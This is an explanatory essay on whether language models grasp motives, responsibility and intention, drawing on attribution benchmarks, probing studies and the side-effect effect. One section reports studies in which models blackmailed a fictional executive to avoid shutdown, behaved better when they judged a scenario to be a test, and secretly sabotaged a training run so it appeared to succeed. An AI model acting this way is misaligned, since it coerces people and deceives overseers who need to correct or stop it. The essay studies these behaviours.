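A generous person is 40 times as likely as anyone else to make the free gift, but only 1.04 times as likely to pay at gunpoint, so we learn almost nothing about Daniel's generosity from the robbery. Our predictions should differ too. If another stranger asks him for money the next day, without a gun, we should put the chance that he gives at about 66% after the free gift and 10% after the robbery. A tester could ask about the next day without mentioning generosity, which would make it an applied question.

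A model could still pass by lowering its estimate whenever a story mentions a gun. To rule that out, the tester needs stories in which Daniel is wrong about whether he is in danger. In one, the stranger has a gun under his coat and mutters a threat, but Daniel is wearing headphones, notices neither, and takes him for a beggar. Daniel then has the same reasons for giving as he would if there had been no threat. In another, the stranger is only pressing a banana against the inside of his pocket, but Daniel takes it for a weapon.

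| What happens before Daniel gives the money | Chance that he is generous, going by the word "gun" | Chance that he is generous, going by his reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger asks for help | 82% | 82% |
| The stranger points a gun at him | 10% | 10% |
| The stranger has a gun and makes a threat, but Daniel notices neither | 10% | 82% |
| The stranger has a banana in his pocket, and Daniel takes it for a weapon | 82% | 10% |

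The last two stories combine a false-belief task with a question about motives. What Daniel's action shows about him depends on what he believes about the danger, whether or not the danger is real.

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares the same act done freely, done under threat, and done after a threat the person didn't hear. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) has a related design. It tests for the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to attribute people's behaviour too much to their character and too little to their circumstances. The model reads about a controversial action, either as the person who did it or as an observer, and chooses between explanations based on character and explanations based on circumstances. It shows the most bias if it cites circumstances as the actor and character as the observer. Because the circumstances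 are the same in both versions, a model that always cited circumstances would show no bias, even if it would also cite them to explain a gift given freely.

People make this error too. In 1967, the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had volunteers read essays for or against Fidel Castro. The volunteers tended to think the writers believed what they had written, even when they knew the writers had not chosen their side. Many people might therefore rate Daniel as somewhat generous after the robbery, so a tester would need human answers to the same stories before calling a model's answer wrong.

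### The general, the platoon leader and the soldier

A large recent study does include people who act under orders or pressure, although it asks how responsible they are and not what they want. Yu, Kong and colleagues, in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), start from psychological theories of how people assign responsibility and blame when something bad happens. They label each person in a story on five dimensions:

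- Intention: did the person deliberately do the action, whatever they hoped would come of it?
- Voluntariness: did the person act freely, and not because of a threat, an order or pressure?
- Foreknowledge: did the person know what would happen, or should they have foreseen it?
- Controllability: did the person have the practical means to prevent it?
- Obligation: did the person have a duty to prevent it?

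In one story, a general on an artillery exercise orders a platoon leader to choose one of two abandoned buildings and strike it. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on A anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries it out, injuring the workers. The model has to rate each of the three people's responsibility as high, medium, low or none, and then rate their blame on the same scale.

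All three acted intentionally, but the general did not know about the workers, and the soldier knew but was following an order. Only the platoon leader knew about the workers and was free to spare them, so an observer who considers knowledge and freedom would presumably blame the platoon leader most. A model that used only whether an action was deliberate could not tell the three apart, and one that used only who fired the shell would pick the soldier.

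The full test has 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. About five-eighths concern stories that Yu and colleagues built from 11 templates, and the rest concern conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Two social psychologists separately answered all 8,800 original questions, and the researchers kept only the 87% on which the two agreed. This gives each question a clear answer but removes the cases that people find hardest to judge.

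None of the 32 models agreed with the psychologists very often. Grok-4.3 agreed most often, averaging 58% across responsibility and blame. On responsibility alone, GPT-5-mini scored highest at 56.9%, compared with 40.9% for a program that always gave the most common answer. The Claude, Gemini and GPT models in the study were small or fast versions, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini. Larger open models agreed with the psychologists more often than smaller ones, so the strongest models of late 2026 might well do better.

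### What a small text classifier can do

Yu and colleagues also trained mBERT, a much older and smaller language model, solely to sort texts into the four answers. It scored 43.5% on responsibility, about the same as Gemma3-4B, and 31.6% on blame, slightly below Llama3.1-8B.

More surprisingly, the study's appendix shows that mBERT agreed with the psychologists on blame in the Reddit stories about 63% of the time, more often than any of the 32 language models. mBERT had the advantage of training on other questions from the same set, together with the psychologists' answers. The researchers also split the questions at random, so it could have trained on the Chinese version of a story and then been tested on the English one. Even so, nobody would credit mBERT with a model of the mind, and its result shows how well a model can judge real conflicts using learned associations between wordings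 and answers.

mBERT did much worse when it had to compare people within one story than when it labelled them one at a time. Yu and colleagues measured how well each model's ranking of the characters matched the psychologists', on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation. For responsibility in stories about chains of command, mBERT scored 0.04 and Grok-4.3 scored 0.32. In stories where nobody gave orders or supervised anyone, mBERT scored 0.19 and Grok-4.3 scored 0.67. Ranking is a better test here than labelling because the model has to give different answers for the general and the soldier from the same text.

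Grok-4.3's lower score for chains of command suggests it had trouble working out how orders affect responsibility. The psychologists also agreed less often about these stories than about the ones without orders, so part of the difficulty comes from the stories themselves.

### Accuracy when people are not free

The appendix also reports each model's accuracy separately for people who had or lacked each of the five properties. These are the results for Grok-4.3:

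| Property | Responsibility: person lacks it | Responsibility: person has it | Blame: person lacks it | Blame: person has it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 49.5% | 58.6% | 61.9% | 59.2% |
| Voluntariness | 56.6% | 66.6% | 60.3% | 62.9% |
| Foreknowledge | 48.4% | 63.0% | 59.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability | 46.6% | 61.8% | 58.5% | 61.0% |
| Obligation | 61.4% | 55.3% | 61.9% | 59.4% |

When a person had not acted freely, Grok-4.3 agreed with the psychologists 10 percentage points less often about responsibility, but only about 3 points less often about blame. GPT-5-mini showed a similar gap for responsibility (59.2% agreement, against 70.1% when the person had acted freely) and almost none for blame. This could mean that models correctly treat coercion as excusing people from blame but are less reliable at judging how far it reduces their responsibility.

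The figures can't establish that, because the groups contain different stories with different mixes of right answers. For example, if the psychologists nearly always held free agents highly responsible, a model could score well on those stories just by answering "high". Yu and colleagues make the same point and warn against treating these differences as effects of the dimensions.

It is also unclear how much recognising coercion helps a model on this test. The researchers wrote a simple rule based on attribution theory and gave it the correct labels for all five dimensions, including whether each person had acted freely. Its answers matched the psychologists' on 46.9% of the blame questions and only 33.5% of the responsibility questions, which is worse than always giving the most common answer. A better rule might score higher with the same labels. But a model could also identify every case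 of coercion and still give it a different weight than the psychologists do.

Telling the models to consider voluntariness did not help much either. Their average accuracy was 41.9% when prompted to analyse the five dimensions before answering, 40.5% when they answered directly, and 43.1% when they reasoned step by step. Reminders about Mary's ignorance had helped models far more, but those reminders contained the answer to the mental-state question. This prompt gave only the names of the dimensions, so the models had to work out the values themselves.

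The largest gap comes from the study's design, because each character's role in the template stories fixes whether they act voluntarily. Yu and colleagues varied what a subordinate knew and could have prevented, but did not write a version in which the same subordinate did the same thing without an order. A model could therefore treat "soldier" or "employee" as a sign of reduced freedom without working out why that person acted. The Reddit stories don't have this problem, but they don't come in matched pairs.

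### Can researchers find "voluntary" inside a model?

Yu and colleagues next tested whether models represented the five dimensions just before they answered. They trained probes on the activations of five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the template stories, they trained each probe on seven types of event and tested it on an eighth, so a probe trained on events such as laboratory accidents and drownings might be tested on a military strike. Random guessing would score 50%.

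The probes for intention and obligation came close to 90% in Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models. Foreknowledge was harder to detect, and the results for voluntariness and controllability varied more from model to model.

To check these results, the researchers shuffled the labels before training. The probes fell to about 50%, so the training procedure itself was not producing the high scores. The researchers also trained a classifier on short strings of characters from the story, without access to the model's activations. The probes beat this classifier at most layers in the three larger models, but not consistently in the two smaller ones. In those two, the probes may have found little beyond what the wording already showed.

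To test whether the models used this information, the researchers steered them by adding the direction a probe had found to the activations just before the answer. They then checked whether the judgment changed as the theory predicts. For instance, strengthening "voluntary" should make a model blame someone more. To pass, steering had to shift the judgment the right way in reliably more than half of the questions. It also had to do better than a push of the same size in a random direction and a push along a direction learned from shuffled labels.

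Intention and obligation passed for both responsibility and blame in all five models when the researchers intervened 60% or 80% of the way through the layers. Voluntariness also passed in every model, but only at some intermediate layers, and controllability passed least often.

These results are weaker evidence than they seem, because two of the five models could hardly do the task. Llama-3.2-1B agreed with the psychologists on about 14% of the responsibility questions, below the 25% expected from choosing at random among the four answers. DeepSeek-R1-1.5B's rankings of the characters were almost unrelated to the psychologists'. Yet steering along "intention" worked in both models, and steering along "voluntariness" worked in DeepSeek-R1-1.5B for both judgments at both of those depths.

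One possible explanation is that the probes partly picked up the model's upcoming answer. Just before a model answers "high", its activations must contain something that leads to that answer. If the model tends to answer "high" about people who acted deliberately, a probe trained to detect intention could learn to detect the upcoming answer, and pushing activations along the probe's direction would then produce more blame. Comparisons with a random direction or shuffled labels would not reveal this.

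The researchers' other experiment avoids much of this problem. They moved the probes to the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, and could still read the dimensions, with an average of 73.8% across models, layers and dimensions. But steering at that point changed the final judgment much less consistently. So there is decent evidence that small models represent whether someone acted deliberately, some evidence that they represent whether someone acted freely, and weaker evidence that they use either to reach a judgment. Nobody has repeated the experiment on a large model.

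### An executive with a secret

Making a threat also seems to require understanding motives, because the person making it has to know what the victim wants to avoid. In June 2025, Anthropic published an experiment in which language models made threats without anyone asking them to. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* recounts that Claude Opus 4 had access to the email system of a fictional company, Summit Bridge. The emails showed that the company was about to shut the model down and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible, was having an affair.

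Claude threatened him in a message quoted in PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Systems Can Misbehave if Cornered, Anthropic Says*. After listing the people who would receive evidence of the affair, Claude wrote, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

Anthropic and its collaborators tested each of 16 models 100 times. Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. According to *Good Models, Bad Choices*, a run counted only if another model judged the message to be attempted blackmail and an automatic search found the right address and threatening words in it. The researchers had closed off the alternatives, for example by telling the models that the company's decision makers were unavailable and would not change their minds.

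The threat works only if Kyle wants to keep the affair secret, believes that the model can expose it, cares more about keeping the secret than about the shutdown, and is able to cancel the shutdown. A model that had worked this out would be using a causal model of Kyle's mind to change what he does. But the same message is also an obvious next scene in a familiar kind of story. The emails set a deadline, reveal a guilty secret and leave nobody else to appeal to, so most readers could guess what comes next without thinking much about Kyle.

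Anthropic raised this possibility itself. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post about the report, Willison quotes its warning that the prompts placed many important facts side by side. This might have led a model to use the affair simply because it was in the prompt, a "Chekhov's gun" effect named after the playwright's advice that a gun on stage in the first act should go off later.

### Does the model understand Kyle, or know the story?

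When the researchers removed the threats to the models and their goals, all but one of the models behaved harmlessly, so knowing about Kyle's affair was not usually enough to lead to blackmail. The threat of replacement mattered more than the particular goal. CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure* reports that many models still blackmailed when the researchers gave them no goal, and that the models gave reasons such as self-preservation or distrust of the executive. We can't learn much from either result about whether the models understood Kyle, because a blackmail story also needs a blackmailer with a motive, and a model that was completing the plot would respond to the same changes.

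Some of the models' other actions fit poorly with a careful reading of Kyle's motives. thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* includes an account of Claude emailing Kyle's wife about the affair and of Gemini sending the incriminating emails to the whole company. Once the affair is exposed, Kyle can no longer keep it secret by canceling the shutdown, so he loses that reason to cancel it. The models may have been trying to get him dismissed, which would be a different plan but not a foolish one. Or they may have used a dramatic fact without considering what Kyle would do next.

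A tester could separate the two hypotheses by changing Kyle's motives, much as Ullman made Sam's popcorn bag transparent. In one version, Kyle has already told his wife and the board about the affair. In another, he wants the affair to come out because he is looking for a way to leave his job. A model that understands why the threat works should not send it in either version, while a model that is completing the plot would be more likely to send it anyway. The tester could also give Kyle a less familiar secret, such as an anonymous donation he is anxious to hide, and see whether the model recognises that it could use this secret to threaten him in the same way.

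The models' written reasoning often mentions leverage. Grok 3 Beta, for example, called the plan "risky and unethical" but decided that it might still be the most effective way to force a delay. Such passages don't settle the question, because the reasons a model writes down are not always the ones that lead to its action. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested how written reasons affect the action in four open reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1. For each model, they took 20 chains of reasoning that had ended in blackmail, removed one sentence at a time, and let the model continue from that point 100 times. If the idea in the sentence came back later, they kept removing it until it no longer returned.

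Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", were the easiest to remove, and removing them barely changed what the model did. Sentences that made a plan, such as one proposing to email Kyle and make clear that the affair would come out, had more effect. Macar and colleagues conclude that the decision seems to come from noticing leverage and forming a plan, and that the talk of survival looks more like a justification added afterwards.

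This makes it less likely that the models were acting out a story about a machine that is afraid to die, but it doesn't show what they understood about Kyle. A plan to expose the affair could come from reasoning about what he wants or from knowing how blackmail usually goes. The experiment did not vary his wishes, so we can't tell which. The emails also kept the threat of replacement in front of the model throughout, so it still had a reason to preserve itself after the sentence about survival was removed.

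Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations for 171 emotion concepts, such as "calm" and "desperate". Changing the activations along these directions changed how often the model resorted to blackmail. The directions respond to meaning and not just to emotional words. For example, when a user reported taking a painkiller, "terrified" became more active if only the number giving the dose was changed, from a safe amount to a life-threatening one. The researchers think the model has learned from human writing how people in various emotional states behave, and applies this to the assistant character whose words it produces.

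The same emotion directions affect the model's behaviour in many situations, so it is doing more than repeating a memorised plot. But this mainly helps to explain how the model plays the blackmailer. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the directions represent whichever emotion matters at that point in the text and do not by themselves keep a lasting record of how any one person feels.

### What changes when the model thinks it is a test?

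In one version of the experiment, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real before it acted. It blackmailed Kyle in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being evaluated.

The large difference has more than one possible explanation. Claude may have taken Kyle's interests and its own more seriously when it believed they were at stake, or it may have behaved well because it thought someone was watching. Both would require some grasp of the situation. Claude could also have been continuing a different story, since an AI in a story that recognizes a test usually passes it. In addition, the researchers did not assign Claude its conclusion about whether the situation was real. Some runs may have leaned towards blackmail from the start, and a model already forming such a plan might be more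 inclined to write that the situation is real.

How researchers present the choice also matters. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, gave Qwen2.5-32B the same kind of dilemma in several forms, from a one-word choice between two options to a mailbox that it had to search. In each case, it could keep its goal only by doing something harmful. Adding a fictional background made it more likely to refuse. It was more likely to do harm when it had to respond by using a tool instead of ordinary text. The more facts it had to discover for itself, the less often it did harm.

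In most of the runs without harm, Qwen neither refused nor reached the point of acting, so the lower rate did not mean that it had decided against causing harm. This supports Anthropic's concern about Chekhov's gun, at least for this model. A prompt that puts the affair next to the shutdown helps the model infer that the affair could be used to prevent the shutdown.

Blackmail rates are a poor guide to social understanding because a model can understand leverage and decline to use it. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* repeated the scenario with smaller open models and found rates of 28% for Gemma 3 12B and 18% for Ministral 8B, but only 4% for Qwen 2.5 72B and 3% for Llama 3.1 70B. Gemma and Ministral are unlikely to have understood Kyle better than the much larger Qwen and Llama models did.

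Newer Claude models no longer blackmail him. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) revisited the problem at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. The company now attributes the behaviour partly to internet stories about evil AI. To correct it, according to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic trained Claude on new stories in which AI characters in a similar position choose differently and explain their values. By May 2026, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero on the test.

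If stories caused the blackmail and other stories stopped it, that favours the view that the models were following a plot, but not conclusively, because people also learn from fiction how others think and how they should respond. The other stories changed what Claude does with Kyle's secret, but a blackmail score of zero can't show whether Claude knows why the secret matters to Kyle.

Recent models also do harm in less familiar situations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put Gemini 3.1 Pro in charge of a simulated training run to which it had objected. In one trial, it reasoned that if it cancelled the job, its colleagues would notice and "would likely simply restart it". It secretly replaced a file instead, so that the job would appear to succeed. It was predicting what other people would find out and how they would react, and no well-known story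 contains that prediction. It secretly interfered in 11 of 20 trials, and did so at least as often when it had written that the situation might be a test. Lynch and colleagues chose the scenario because it produced failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

They also had to decide whether a model had made a mistake or had knowingly acted against people's wishes. They looked at what it seemed to believe, what else it could have done, and how its behaviour changed in similar scenarios. One would ask the same questions about Daniel and his wallet.

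### When a model receives the threat

Language models can also be threatened. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) had one AI agent press another to approve something it was assessing. Some attacking models almost always used "do this or else" threats, while others never did. The two Claude models made threats in fewer than 1% of their conversations but used a tool that punished the other agent in about a quarter of them.

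The threatened agents usually recognised that they were being pressured. When they refused to approve despite a threat, they described the pressure as coercion in 80% of cases and said it had no bearing on their assessment in 77%. In 13% of its refusals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 also said that giving in would itself be a failure.

These agents distinguished what someone was pushing them to say from what they had concluded about the work. But the threat was in the message they had just read, so they only had to recognise it. The percentages also leave out the agents that gave in. A harder test would show a third model an approval that followed a threat and ask what the agent really thought of the work. The third model should give the approval about as much weight as Daniel's gift at gunpoint. If the threat had gone to an inbox that the agent never opened, the model should give the approval full weight.

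## Are a model's explanations of motives connected to its judgments?

The AI agents that refused to give in to threats usually added that the pressure had not affected their assessment. Such explanations sound like reports of how the speaker decided, whether or not they are. So do explanations of other people's behaviour. Suppose a model writes that a doctor called Bauer was right to report a fraud, because she wanted to help the people it was hurting. This contains a verdict on what Dr Bauer did and a claim about her motive. The word "because" also suggests that the model worked out the motive first and based its verdict on it.

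A model could reach the same verdict on Dr Bauer as most people and still misread what she wanted. It could also name the right motive without having used it to reach the verdict, if training had taught it to associate whistleblowers with praise. Researchers can check verdicts and motives by comparing a model's answers with people's. To learn how the model reached its verdict, they have to change something it relies on and see whether its answer changes.

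### A doctor who reports a colleague

In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) gave five models a story in which Dr Schmitt, a hospital physician, bills a health insurer for services that patients never received, and Dr Bauer finds out. In one version, Dr Bauer tells nobody. In the others, Dr Bauer informs the hospital's compliance department, an outside regulator or a national newspaper.

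Each respondent read one version and rated 28 statements on a six-point scale. Sixteen were about Dr Bauer's character and twelve were about motives, with three each for duty, a wish to help others, self-interest and hostility towards a colleague. The human ratings came from two samples in an earlier study, with 125 and 742 people. Wu and Dreher ran each model 200 times per version for each sample, telling it each time to answer as a German member of the public of a specified age and gender.

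The models' ratings of Dr Bauer's character followed people's fairly closely. In the comparison with the smaller sample, the correlation between each model's average ratings and people's was between 0.90 and 0.95. But each correlation compares only four averages, one per version, so it can be high despite a large disagreement. Llama-3.1-8B's correlation was 0.92 even though it rated Dr Bauer's character almost the same for staying silent (4.09) as for going to the newspaper (4.08).

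The models differed from people much more on motives. The table shows how much the average ratings changed when Dr Bauer reported the fraud in any of the three ways instead of staying silent.

| Respondent | Wish to help | Hostility | Duty | Self-interest | Good character |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (smaller sample) | −0.01 | +0.66 | +2.55 | −0.80 | +1.23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +3.52 | −0.38 | +3.93 | −3.07 | +2.61 |
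| GPT-4o | +2.60 | −0.15 | +3.62 | −0.73 | +2.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.15 | +0.49 | +4.95 | −2.76 | +2.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.74 | −0.20 | +1.74 | −1.06 | +1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.65 | +0.26 | +0.62 | −0.31 | +0.62 |

People thought a doctor who reported the fraud had a stronger sense of duty but no greater wish to help anyone, and they suspected more hostility. Every model gave a higher rating for wanting to help when the doctor reported the fraud. Three of the five rated hostility slightly lower in that case, and only Gemini's ratings came close to matching people's suspicion. Averaged over all the versions, the models rated hostility about one point lower than people did.

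The prompts told the models to answer as an ordinary person would, so the models also failed to predict what other people would think of Dr Bauer. This does not show that the models are wrong about whistleblowers, because nobody can check what Dr Bauer wanted, and the people who suspected hostility may have been unfair.

### Did the motive lead to the verdict?

Among people, each extra point of suspected hostility went with a character rating 0.13 to 0.15 points lower, when the other motives stayed the same. In most of the models this link was weaker, ranging from 0.07 points lower to 0.01 points higher. The difference from people was statistically significant for every model except Gemini. Perhaps suspecting a whistleblower of hostility affects the models' character ratings less than it affects people's. But the models' ratings also bunched together near the top of the scale, which makes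 the link hard to estimate. In two versions of the story, Gemini's score for duty was the same in every run.

Even a strong link would not show how a model reached its verdict. It might infer what Dr Bauer wanted and judge her character from that. Or it might start from a general approval of whistleblowers and give high marks to every statement that sounds good and low marks to the rest. Either process would make the motive and character ratings rise and fall together. The models returned all 28 ratings in one reply and gave no reasons, so Wu and Dreher draw no conclusion about how the models computed them.

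The results for DeepSeek, GPT-4o and gpt-oss fit general approval of whistleblowing rather well, since reporting raised their ratings of both favourable motives and lowered their ratings of both unfavourable ones. The results would also fit a model that reasons properly about motives but takes a charitable view of whistleblowers. A tester could distinguish these explanations by changing Dr Bauer's reason for reporting the fraud. For example, she could have known about it for a year and reported it on the day Dr Schmitt was promoted over her. The model's verdict should then become less favourable if it depends on her motive, but stay about the same if it comes from approval of whistleblowing.

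An earlier study, *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), examined what affects models' judgments, using 206 stories from psychology papers about who caused an outcome or whether an act was permissible. Experts labelled each story with details known to affect people's answers, such as whether someone knew what would happen and whether a harm was a means to an end or a side effect. Newer models generally agreed with people more often than older ones, but they weighted these details quite differently from people. With "ambiguous" as a third possible answer, GPT-4 agreed with people more than any other model did, on 43% of the questions about causes and 42% of those about permissibility.

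### The chairman who did not care

People's judgments of intention depend on more than what someone was aiming at. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, described a company chairman who hears that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. He replies that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants to make money. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In a second version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman is just as indifferent.

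Knobe put the stories to people in a Manhattan park, 39 for each version. When the programme did harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally, but when it did good, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. A similar pair of stories about a lieutenant and his soldiers gave 77% and 30%. Philosophers call this asymmetry the side-effect effect, or the Knobe effect. If an intention is what someone is aiming at, the chairman intended neither outcome, because he foresaw both but aimed only at profit.

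Researchers disagree about the cause. *The Knobe Effect*, a review of the debate, divides the explanations into those that appeal to our concept of intentional action and those that do not. People may think of an outcome as intentional partly because it is bad, or they may choose the word "intentionally" because they want to blame the chairman. In a reply to his critics Adams and Steadman, Knobe notes that they accepted his finding about how people talk, so the dispute was over what it shows.

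We also learn more about the chairman when he approves the harmful programme. Almost anyone would approve a programme that makes money and helps the environment, but fewer people would approve one they knew would do harm. For the same reason, Daniel's free gift was more informative than the money he handed over at gunpoint. This may explain why people judge the chairman's character more harshly in the first version, but it doesn't mean that he was aiming to do harm.

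### The same bias in language models

*Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) tested open models from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on 80 stories about actions with side effects, half of them harmful and half good. In one story, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing but not caring that it will kill babies. The models rated how intentionally he caused the deaths on a scale from 0 to 10.

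The researchers compared a base version of each model, which had been through only the main phase of training, with a fine-tuned version, which had also had the later training towards human preferences. The table shows the fine-tuned models' average ratings and the gap between harms and benefits before and after fine-tuning. The human figures come from 22 people who rated 20 of the stories.

| Respondent | Harms | Benefits | Gap | Gap before fine-tuning |
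|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7.62 | 4.47 | 3.15 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.15 | 6.55 | 1.60 | 0.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 8.06 | 6.39 | 1.67 | 0.06 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.92 | 6.09 | 3.83 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 9.83 | 3.76 | 6.07 | 0.39 |

Fine-tuning widened the gap in every model, and the largest model's gap grew to nearly twice that of humans. Raimondi and colleagues think the base models had learned the bias from human text but did not express it, because predicting text does not require consistent judgments. They think training towards human preferences then caused the models to express it.

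A simpler possibility is that base models give plausible numbers that depend little on the story, because they have not learned to answer questions. They would then show no side-effect effect, but they would also fail to distinguish a planned murder from an accident. Testing them on stories with such obvious answers would show whether they were judging intention at all.

### Where in the model is the bias?

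To locate the bias, Raimondi and colleagues used activation patching, copying the base version's activations for a story into the fine-tuned version one layer at a time. Patching the most effective layer reduced the gap to zero in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and to 0.03 in Gemma-2-9B. They conclude that a specific set of middle and later layers encodes the bias, and that patching removes it in a targeted way.

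The method cannot locate the bias that precisely. Each layer builds on the ones below it, so replacing the activations at layer 15 with the base model's effectively undoes the fine-tuning in all of the first 15 layers. The patch shows that the bias depends on changes fine-tuning made somewhere in those layers, but not which ones.

The researchers' own tests of general ability suggest that the patch undoes more than the bias. Average scores on four standard tests fell by no more than about 1.5 points, but Mistral's average includes two large changes that nearly cancel out. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the patched model scored 46%, compared with 56% for the fine-tuned version and 43% for the base version. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the patched model scored 59%, the same as the base version and six points above the fine-tuned one. The patch seems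 to have removed Mistral's bias partly by making the model more like its base version.

The experiment shows that the bias comes from changes that fine-tuning made inside these models. It leaves open whether those changes gave the models something like a human concept of intentional action or a habit of answering "intentional" when something terrible happens.

### Does sharing a human bias show understanding?

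A model could show the side-effect effect because it judges intention the way people do and so shares their mistakes, or because it imitates people's answers. Human raters who call harms intentional may reward models for doing so, and a model could satisfy them by connecting words such as "kill" and "knew" with high ratings. Both explanations predict the gap that Raimondi and colleagues found, so the gap doesn't show which one is right.

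Changing what the chairman knows while keeping the harm the same could show which of the two a model's rating depends on. Suppose his engineers have assured him that the programme is clean, and it poisons a river anyway. People would presumably stop calling the harm intentional, but a model that reacts mainly to the harm would keep its rating high. In another version, the chairman believes that the programme will poison the river and approves it for the profits, but it does no damage. If a tester asked whether he was willing to cause harm, the right answer would depend on his belief, just as Sally's belief explains why she looks in the basket.

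Models might also have learned the effect from the many papers about it, but knowing about an experiment does not make a model answer as its participants did. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran twelve classic studies, including Knobe's, with ten models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Nano in place of the participants. They scored how far the models' data supported the same conclusions as the human data, with 1 for full agreement. The models mostly recognised the studies, yet their average score was only 0.40, and the best combination of model and prompt scored 0.53. These scores pool all twelve studies, so they do not show how well the newer models reproduced the side-effect effect.

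### A cheat sheet for questions about intention

In *Distilling Many-Shot In-Context Learning into a Cheat Sheet*, Honda, Murakami and Zhang (2025) gave GPT-4.1 a set of 100 solved examples from a test of how a typical person would answer questions about causes and intentions. They asked it for a written summary of what it would need to answer the hard ones, and the summary included rules for judging intention. GPT-4.1 then answered 87 new questions using the summary and two examples that showed the format.

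Under the sheet's rule for the chairman, a side effect that someone foresees but does not care about is intentional if it is harmful and not intentional if it is helpful. GPT-4.1 labelled this rule "Knobe effect", a name it probably learned in training. Another rule covers accidents, such as a dart that wobbles in flight. The result is not intentional, even if the thrower wanted it. Under a third rule, when two people's actions combine to cause a problem, the one who broke a rule caused it and the one who had permission did not.

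With the sheet, GPT-4.1 answered 70.9% of the questions correctly, compared with about 50% for guessing yes or no. So a model given a page or two of rules can correctly answer a fair number of questions about causes and intentions. But most of the rules are about causes, and the study doesn't report a separate score for intention.

One of the sheet's examples shows how such rules fail. A hunter shoots at a deer, knowing that the noise will frighten an eagle and not caring. According to the sheet, he did not frighten the eagle intentionally. But like the chairman, he foresaw the effect and was indifferent to it, so under the rule he did frighten it intentionally, unless frightening an eagle does not count as harm. People may well think it is too trivial to count, but the rule sets no threshold for how serious a harm must be. GPT-4.1 listed the example without resolving the conflict.

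Applying the rules also takes interpretation, because GPT-4.1 has to work out from each story what the person foresaw, whether they cared and whether they were in control. The sheet replaces only the last step, which is deciding from the person's state of mind whether to call the act "intentional". A model that follows the sheet could still need a causal model of the mind for the earlier steps. GPT-4.1's ability to use these rules when they are in its prompt also does not mean that it follows them when it answers without the sheet.

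An advantage of written rules is that researchers can edit them. On a different task, which involved working out which person a pronoun refers to, Honda and colleagues noticed that a line in the sheet encouraged GPT-4.1 to guess from common sense when the right answer was "ambiguous". They replaced it with an instruction to use only the given information, and accuracy rose from 87.0% to 89.7%, which is decent evidence that GPT-4.1 was using the sheet.

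### When the stated reason is not the reason

The reasons a model gives for its own answer need the same kind of check. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and wrote step-by-step arguments for it, almost never mentioning the pattern. Across 13 tasks, such biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. In ambiguous stories about people from different social groups, the models also gave answers that fitted stereotypes and justified them with other details.

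Models trained to reason before answering do better, but are still unreliable. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answer into questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Wu and Dreher cite both studies to argue that simply asking the models to explain their ratings would not have solved the problem.

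People also misreport their reasons. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but nobody gave its position as a reason. This doesn't show that the shoppers had no reasons for anything they did. Similarly, when a model doesn't mention a hint, that doesn't show that the rest of its reasoning has no effect on what it does. When Macar and colleagues removed sentences from models' reasoning about blackmail, they found that some of the planning sentences affected what the models went on to do.

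A model can also misreport how it reached its verdict and still be right about the motive. If it writes that Dr Bauer was right because she wanted to protect others, she may indeed have wanted that, even if the model would have praised any whistleblower. To test whether the model relied on its stated reason, a tester could remove that reason from the story. If the model cites Dr Bauer's concern for patients, the new version could make clear that she had none. If the model then gives the same verdict but praises her courage instead, it was probably not relying on the first reason it gave.

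### People who always choose the better bet

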